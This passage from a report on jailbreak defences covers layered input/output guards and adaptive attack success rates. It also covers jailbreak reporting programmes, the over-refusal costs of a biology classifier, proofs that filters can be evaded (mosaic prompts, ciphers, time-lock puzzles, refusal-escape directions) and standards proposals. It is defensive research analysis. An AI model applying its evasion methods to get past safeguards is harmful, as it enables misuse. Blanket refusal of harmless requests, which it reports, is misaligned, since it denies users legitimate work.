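The largest combination lowers attack success from 5.4% of the original level to 2.6%, but adds more than four times as much delay. Users would probably notice a two-second delay, though they might not notice one of half a second.

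Some safeguards added little protection. Adding the guard model XGuard to two output guards raised the reduction in attack success from 83.7% to 84.6%, and adding it to three raised it from 86.7% to 87.6%. Two methods that attach an optimised safety text to the prompt cut attack success by only about 2% each. Three input guards with no check on the answer achieved a 94.2% reduction, nearly the same as the four guards in the table's second row. In that comparison, the main benefit of checking the answer was less damage to answer quality.

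The recommended combinations also worked on two newer small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, reducing attack success by 85–100%. But the combinations wrongly blocked 1–8% of 250 harmless prompts designed to look dangerous, none of which would have been blocked without the guards. Luo and Han used only single-message attacks, chosen because they succeeded against models without these defences, so an attacker who knew the defences might do considerably better.

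Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, tested that possibility. They gave a language model ten attempts at each of 300 harmful requests and let it revise its prompts after reading each reply. The targets were two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. One defence, spotlighting, marks the user's message as data rather than instructions, and another adds a safety reminder. The layered version uses both and then has the model review its own answer in a fresh context. Each cell shows attack success with one fixed prompt, then with ten adaptive attempts:

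| Defence | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% → 74.3% | 21.7% → 47.7% |
| Safety reminder | 23.3% → 60.3% | 8.0% → 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% → 56.7% | 7.0% → 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% → 45.0% | 4.0% → 11.7% |

On Llama, spotlighting and the reminder look equally good against one fixed prompt, but spotlighting fails nearly twice as often as the reminder against ten adaptive attempts. The layered defence does best on both models, though its lead over the reminder on Llama is small enough to be due to chance.

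Most of the extra protection against fixed prompts came from reviewing the answer. On Qwen, adding the reminder to spotlighting lowered attack success only from 20.3% to 18.3%, and the review then lowered it to 9.7%. Three other ways of altering the prompt did not help Qwen, although they helped Llama. The layered defence wrongly refused 49 of 250 harmless but suspicious-looking prompts on Qwen and 64 on Llama, but the review caused only 16 and 4 of those refusals, respectively.

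An earlier version applied its defences only to prompts that a classifier had flagged as risky. The classifier passed 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, and those accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. Anthropic's two-stage system carries a similar risk, because the second classifier never checks what the probe lets through. A first check that uses little compute has to catch nearly every harmful request, even if it also flags many harmless ones.

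The study also complicates the advice from McKenzie and colleagues to make all refusals look alike. In a smaller test of 100 requests on Qwen, the attacker broke the layered defence on 48 when it could read the replies and on 41 when it could not. Most of its advantage came from repeated attempts rather than reading the replies. Uniform refusals may matter more for a system with several separate classifiers, where an attacker can work on one layer at a time.

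### What FAR.AI recommends

Timm and colleagues make five recommendations, based on defences that developers already use and on FAR.AI's experience of breaking models. The limits in the last column draw on the wider research:

| Recommendation | Failure it addresses | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor the model's reasoning | The answer is in a code or language that a filter can't read | The model may not write its plan down |
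| Monitor internal signals | The model understands a disguise that a text filter does not | Harmless scientific work can look suspicious |
| Filter inputs and outputs independently | Plainly harmful requests reach a model that has only its refusal training | Indirect wording and new disguises |
| Train the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's | A user gives the model a new role or tells it not to refuse | Text can imitate a more trusted source |
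| Test combinations of jailbreaks | A model resists each technique alone but not several together | Testers can't try every combination |

The case for monitoring a model's reasoning is that users should have less control over it than over the answer. A user can ask for an answer in cipher, but developers don't have to train the reasoning to follow users' instructions about style. Filters should also check earlier messages in the conversation, because an attacker can spread a harmful request over several of them.

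FAR.AI did not test how much each recommendation helps. The third has the most support from the two studies of combined defences, and Anthropic's results support the second. Training a model to rank its instructions properly is harder to assess. The safety reminder in Bayoumi and colleagues' study is a crude substitute for this training, and the work on role confusion suggests that models may not reliably identify the source of their instructions.

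### After a jailbreak gets through

Some jailbreaks will get past even good layers of safeguards. Gleave and Rich Barton-Cooper of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, say that by August 2026 someone had found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. That model was one of the two that had withstood all of FAR.AI's combinations. When a jailbreak gets through, the developer has to notice it or hear about it, and then fix it.

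Account monitoring can catch an attacker who makes many attempts, but it reduces users' privacy. Anthropic has to store 30 days of conversations from a great many innocent users to find a few attackers. Monitoring is less useful against someone who needs only one answer and gets it early.

Outside researchers may find what monitoring misses, but they often have nowhere suitable to report it. Anthropic and OpenAI run reward programmes for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply, sign a confidentiality agreement and let their findings be graded on criteria they can't see. They need permission to discuss a jailbreak even after it has been fixed, and it's unclear whether they may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

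Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI either exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws or have no such programme. Google relies on feedback buttons in its products, which let users complain about an answer but not explain the technique that produced it. Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

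Anthropic's new programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Gleave and Barton-Cooper attribute the difference to the pressure that followed Fable 5's suspension, and want the same arrangement for other kinds of harm.

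They also propose narrower confidentiality agreements, public grading criteria, year-round programmes and regular sharing of jailbreaks between companies. Later, an independent clearinghouse would grade reports, warn every affected developer and set a deadline for fixes before researchers could discuss their work in public. It would also publish statistics on how long each company took. Software security has had a similar body, CERT/CC, since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process.

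This should get more jailbreaks fixed, but the comparison with software is weaker for downloadable models. Software users can usually install an update, so publishing the flaw afterwards does less harm. Nobody can recall the copies of a downloadable model that people already have, so a jailbreak that also works on one may remain dangerous indefinitely. The proposal partly addresses this by keeping full prompts and harmful answers confidential and letting researchers publish only a general description.

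Developers may also have a legal reason to avoid such reports, because a record of a known risk could help someone sue them later. Google has said that fixing jailbreaks needs long-term work across several disciplines. Gleave and Barton-Cooper reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. Anthropic retrained Fable 5's cyber classifier within weeks, which supports their view, at least for a known technique.

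### Who pays for the false alarms?

A system with a low average refusal rate can still refuse a few users often. Suppose that one request in 100,000 seeks help with a weapon. A system that refuses 0.05% of traffic would refuse 50 in every 100,000 requests, at least 49 of them harmless. Most users would never notice, but a chemist or biologist might have harmless requests refused every day.

Fable 5 was an extreme case. At launch, Anthropic blocked it from answering almost all biology requests, including everyday questions about symptoms and lab results, and sent them to a weaker model. Anthropic thought Fable 5 could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon, and it chose a very large safety margin rather than delay the release by weeks or months.

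On August 7, 2026, Anthropic narrowed the classifier after rewriting the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulting experts and retraining it on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests were sent to the weaker model. Most of the biology requests the classifier had been blocking were therefore safe to answer by Anthropic's later standard.

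Fable 5 still hands over requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so it remains unsuitable for professional biology research. Harmful requests are hard to distinguish from legitimate ones because medical research often involves dangerous material, and a skilled attacker can describe a weapons project in similar terms. For example, scientists grow live pathogens to make some vaccines, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic parts of snake venom.

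Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals access to Claude Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards. This should allow some of the work that the standard safeguards block, but researchers have to apply and prove who they are, and a stolen or misused account would be more useful to an attacker. Cybersecurity defenders face the same trade-off, as Moussouris argued when Fable 5 returned with a stricter cyber classifier.

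The narrower biology classifier may also be easier to get past. Anthropic checked that it still generally blocked harmful and dual-use research requests, but the announcement gives no figures for jailbreaks. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in July, when the broad classifier was still in place, so the clean result in biology doesn't show how well the narrower one resists the same attacks.

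## Could a safeguard ever block every jailbreak?

A safeguard probably could not block every jailbreak unless it also blocked much of what makes a model useful. A developer could allow only questions and answers from an approved list, but the model would then be little more than a lookup table. For models that people can use freely, researchers have made three mathematical arguments that some jailbreak will always remain. They depend on strong assumptions, and none shows how hard it would be to find a jailbreak for a particular commercial model.

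### Harmless answers with a harmful use

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, studied filters that check one piece of text at a time and either pass it or replace it with a refusal. Such a filter can judge every text correctly and still fail to prevent harm, because harm often depends on what a person does with several answers together. For example, the parts of a malicious program may all have ordinary uses, and if someone asks for them in separate conversations, the filter never checks the whole program.

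This approach, which Glukhov and colleagues call a mosaic prompt, needs no disguise and takes almost no computing. But the user has to know which parts to ask for and how to assemble them. A model that will supply any letter of the alphabet doesn't help someone who wants a secret document, because they would already need to know the text. A mosaic prompt therefore helps an attacker more when the difficulty lies mostly in the parts rather than in assembling them.

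The paper's main theorem assumes that a model can rewrite its answer in any reversible code the user describes, and that the filter sees only the finished answer. For every harmless-looking answer, some code would turn a forbidden text into exactly those words. If the filter must block forbidden texts even in coded form, and has no way to detect which codes the user knows, it must either allow every answer or block them all.

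The proof is sound, but its assumption that a user can use "any code" is very generous. To turn a forbidden text into a particular cake recipe, a user would need a code built for those two texts, which would require already knowing the forbidden text. An ordinary cipher doesn't require that knowledge, but its output usually looks like gibberish, which a developer can choose to block. The theorem also doesn't cover a filter that reads the prompt and the answer together, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does.

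Glukhov and colleagues base their argument about prompts on Rice's theorem (1953), which proves that no general method can determine, for every program, whether it has a given kind of behaviour. A prompt can contain a program, so no filter can always predict what the model will produce by following it. The theorem applies to idealised machines with unlimited memory, not real computers. Antivirus software has much the same limitation and is still useful.

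### A filter that can't keep up with its model

Filters are usually weaker than the models they protect. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that this gap can make it impossible for a filter to block every harmful request. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to open. The steps must be done in order, so extra computers don't help. A filter that must decide before it could open the puzzle can't read a harmful request hidden inside, but a slower and more powerful model can.

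A filter might still block anything that looks like a puzzle. The proof therefore also hides the puzzle in the random choices behind an ordinary-looking prompt. For any filter that is fast enough to fall under the theorem:

chance of blocking a disguised harmful prompt ≈ chance of blocking an innocent prompt

If the filter blocks 1% of innocent prompts from the source that the attacker imitates, it will block only about 1% of the attacker's harmful prompts. To block all of the harmful prompts, it would have to block nearly all of the innocent ones from that source too.

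The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles are as hard to open as cryptographers believe, that innocent prompts are varied enough to imitate, and that the filter has no access to the model's internal workings. It also needs a model that finds the hidden puzzle, opens it and follows the instructions inside. Ball and colleagues construct such a model for the proof and accept that its behaviour may look contrived. They have shown that filtering fails for some possible models, but not that it fails for every model on the market.

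They defend the contrived model by arguing that an outside body that imposes a filter needs it to work on whatever model a company has built, so one counterexample defeats a general guarantee. They also note that flaws cryptographers once thought artificial have led to real losses, including the theft of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network in 2016. These are good reasons not to promise that a filter will always work, but they don't help much in predicting whether a particular product will fail. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) describes the result as holding for any filter-based system and any future technology, without making this distinction.

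The hidden puzzles in the proof are elaborate, but simple encodings can exploit the same gap. Quanta Magazine also reports that researchers used a simple cipher to get past the filters of several commercial chatbots in 2025. A developer can block ciphers like this with a better filter, and the theorem guarantees a bypass only for the elaborate puzzles.

Checking the answer doesn't remove the limit entirely. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) proved that even a filter with more computing time than the model can miss harmful answers. The proof assumes that the harm is extremely hard to recognise, as in their example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain clients. They note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise, so the result has little bearing on plain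 instructions for making a weapon, which a specialist could identify quickly.

Researchers have proved a similar limit for filters that rewrite suspicious prompts instead of blocking them, if the rewriting is mild enough for a hidden watermark to survive.

One way around this limit is to make the filter as powerful as the model, but that would be expensive, and the developer would have to make sure the filter itself was safe. The other is to look inside the model. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model can't guarantee safety and that government auditors should have access to internals such as the weights. Their theorem doesn't cover the activation probe in Fable 5, because the probe reads the model's own computation. The theorem therefore leaves open whether probes can catch every jailbreak.

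### When refusing and helping use the same parts

A third argument, from *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (Chen, Liu and Cao, 2026), applies to the model's own refusals, with no outer filter. A language model converts a prompt into a long list of numbers. Small changes to those numbers can affect how likely the model is to answer, how it interprets the request, or both. A refusal-escape direction is a change that makes the model more likely to answer a harmful request without altering how it interprets the request.

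In simplified form:

escape direction = direction that most increases answering − the part of it that changes the meaning

Suppose a prompt consisted of two numbers, and its meaning depended only on the first. If the model's tendency to answer rose fastest in the direction (3, 4), removing the part that changes the meaning would leave (0, 4). An attacker could then make the model more likely to answer by changing only the second number. In an ideally safe model, the remainder would be (0, 0) for every harmful prompt, so refusal would depend on meaning alone.

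Chen and colleagues show that the escape direction is the sum of contributions from different parts of the model. Developers can't directly adjust some of these, such as the contributions from the steps that rescale numbers between layers. The more flexible attention and feed-forward layers would have to cancel these out, but the model also needs those layers to answer harmless questions well. Chen and colleagues prove that if the two tasks require different behaviour from the layers, no choice of weights can do both exactly.

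The proof treats the model's calculations as analytic functions, functions so smooth that their values in any small region determine their values throughout the connected region around it. If the layers cancelled the escape directions perfectly around harmful prompts, that would also determine what they did around harmless prompts, leaving no freedom to be useful there.

The word "exactly" greatly limits the result, because an analytic function can come as close as we like to one target in one region and to a quite different target in another. The theorem therefore allows a useful model with almost no escape directions, though a real model may be too small or too hard to train to get there. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that partial suppression may be enough in practice. They call the trade-off conditional because they haven't proved that the two jobs conflict in every real model.

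Their experiments used five open models with 4 to 14 billion weights and five automated attacks. Nearly all of the measured shift from refusing to answering followed the escape directions. This is weaker support than it seems, because the team defined each prompt's meaning by the single direction that most affected refusal in the plain version. Any influence from words the jailbreak added therefore counted as an escape by definition. They also studied only successful jailbreaks and left the comparison with failed ones to future work.

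The idea covers simple rewordings as well as elaborate attacks, because it applies to any change that keeps the meaning. But an attacker types words and can't adjust the numbers freely. An escape direction may not correspond to any text a person could write, or may be too weak to turn a refusal into an answer. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a simple jailbreak exists, and it doesn't apply to classifiers outside the model.

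### What the proofs leave out

Even if a proof shows that some jailbreak exists, an attacker still has to find it. Every password can be guessed in principle, but a random password of eight lower-case letters is one of about 209 billion possibilities, and the search is hopeless if the website locks the account after ten wrong guesses. Cryptographers also rely on tasks that are possible in principle but difficult in practice. Anyone can open the time-lock puzzles in the proof by Ball and colleagues with enough computation, and the puzzles are useful only because that computation takes time.

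Other fields of security accept that a determined attacker may eventually succeed, so they try to make attacks expensive, slow and visible. Glukhov and colleagues draw this lesson from their theorems and recommend treating misuse as a security problem, by limiting what each user and each connected tool can do and monitoring how people use the model. Anthropic's programmes for vetted biologists and security partners are access controls of this kind.

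Anthropic makes the same argument for Fable 5 and predicts that someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. It compares jailbreaks to software flaws, which all software has. But it concedes, in a footnote to its announcement of the model's return, that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch. A programmer can often correct the faulty line, whereas a developer who retrains a classifier on one jailbreak can't be sure which similar ones still work.

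The effort needed to break a model can also drop suddenly. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, defenders were making headway in January 2026, but in February Boundary Point Jailbreaking made new jailbreaks easier to find. In April, the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. The same model later withstood all of FAR.AI's ready-made combinations. Estimates of how hard a model is to break are therefore of little use unless they give a date and describe the attacker.

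### Where the argument from cost is weak

Making attacks harder reduces how many succeed, which is enough for some harms but not for others. If 1,000 people try to misuse a model and its safeguards stop 99.9% of them, one person still succeeds. A bank would be happy with that result against card fraud, but even one success may be unacceptable if the person is building a biological weapon.

Making jailbreaks harder also mainly deters people who aren't very determined. Gleave and Barton-Cooper cite reports that some former members of Boko Haram said unequivocally that they were willing to use chemical or biological weapons. People like that may keep trying longer than a casual user would.

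Monitoring helps only if someone acts on it in time, because a developer can't take back an answer. There may still be time to stop someone from building a physical weapon, since they have to obtain materials and do difficult practical work. A cyberattack can follow much sooner, especially if the model runs the attack itself.

The argument is also weaker when people can copy a jailbreak. The person who finds it pays for the search, but everyone else pays only to use it:

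average cost per user = cost of finding it ÷ number of users + cost of using it once

Suppose a jailbreak costs $14,000 to find, roughly FAR.AI's lower limit for Fable 5, and $2 to use. An attacker working alone pays $14,002. If 1,000 people share the jailbreak, the average cost is $16 per person. A jailbreak that needs a new search for every request is much harder to share this way.

Sharing a jailbreak widely also makes the developer more likely to notice it, so the outcome depends on whether the developer fixes it before many people have used it. Gleave and Barton-Cooper warn that attackers could use a public jailbreak to collect dangerous information from every affected model before the developers patch them. They also cite an earlier warning from Anthropic that without well-paid, legitimate ways to report jailbreaks, a malicious researcher may sell one on the black market.

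Anthropic's draft severity scale partly accounts for copying. A technique that a trusted researcher keeps confidential scores zero for discoverability, so a leak can raise its rating even if the model hasn't changed. Assessors can also raise a jailbreak's rating if combining it with other unfixed jailbreaks makes it much more dangerous. This partly addresses the mosaic problem, where each piece looks minor by itself.

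### What to ask for instead of perfection

In June 2026, the US government reportedly asked Anthropic to rule out all jailbreaks, which probably no useful model could do. The administration's general policy was much looser. Its June 2 executive order set up voluntary testing of the most advanced models before release and explicitly avoided a licensing system, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). An official told Axios that President Trump "does not want to hurt the industry". But ten days later, the Commerce Department used export licensing to restrict Fable 5. Developers therefore had no mandatory standard to meet and couldn't be sure that passing the voluntary tests would be enough to avoid restrictions.

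Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence. In the meantime, it has offered government testers early access to its models and safeguards, and has promised to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks. It also wants a voluntary industry-wide standard, and eventually regulation that applies equally to every frontier developer.

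The company promises to start deploying temporary protections against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. Its example is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. A public standard should require action well before attacks reach that point.

CNAS would have the government do more of the work. The Commerce Department's CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants of it and test them on other companies' models. They would also meet developers every month to assess whether attackers or defenders were ahead. The response would depend on the jailbreak's severity, ranging from a simple patch to identity checks or, in the worst cases, an end to public access. The government could also strengthen the computer systems that attackers were likely to target, which would help whichever model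 the attackers used.

Under the proposal, a jailbreak's severity would depend partly on whether it works only for single answers or also for long tasks the model carries out by itself. Anthropic's draft scale has no separate score for this. Such a score would have helped describe the UK institute's partial jailbreak of Fable 5.

Gleave and Barton-Cooper want researchers to be able to appeal to an independent expert if they dispute a developer's grading of a jailbreak. The developer's leadership would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and the developer would publish how often this happened. They also cite the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 Safety Index, which graded how well companies assess risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−.

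These proposals could be combined into one standard. It could start with simple tricks and fail any model that publicly known techniques can reliably break, like the Minimal Standard in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. It could then require models to withstand a set number of hours of specialist testing, with more hours for fields where a single jailbreak could do more damage. Developers should also have deadlines for detecting and fixing new jailbreaks, because even one that was hard to find becomes easy to use once people share it.

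Specialist hours are an imperfect measure because a weak team can spend a long time finding nothing. A developer could meet the requirement by hiring such a team, so an independent body would need to choose the testers and update their methods as attacks improve.

For the most dangerous abilities, any realistic amount of testing may be too little to rule out a rare successful jailbreak. In that case, a standard could require developers to leave such abilities out of public models instead of relying on safeguards to block access to them. Anthropic didn't do this with Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.
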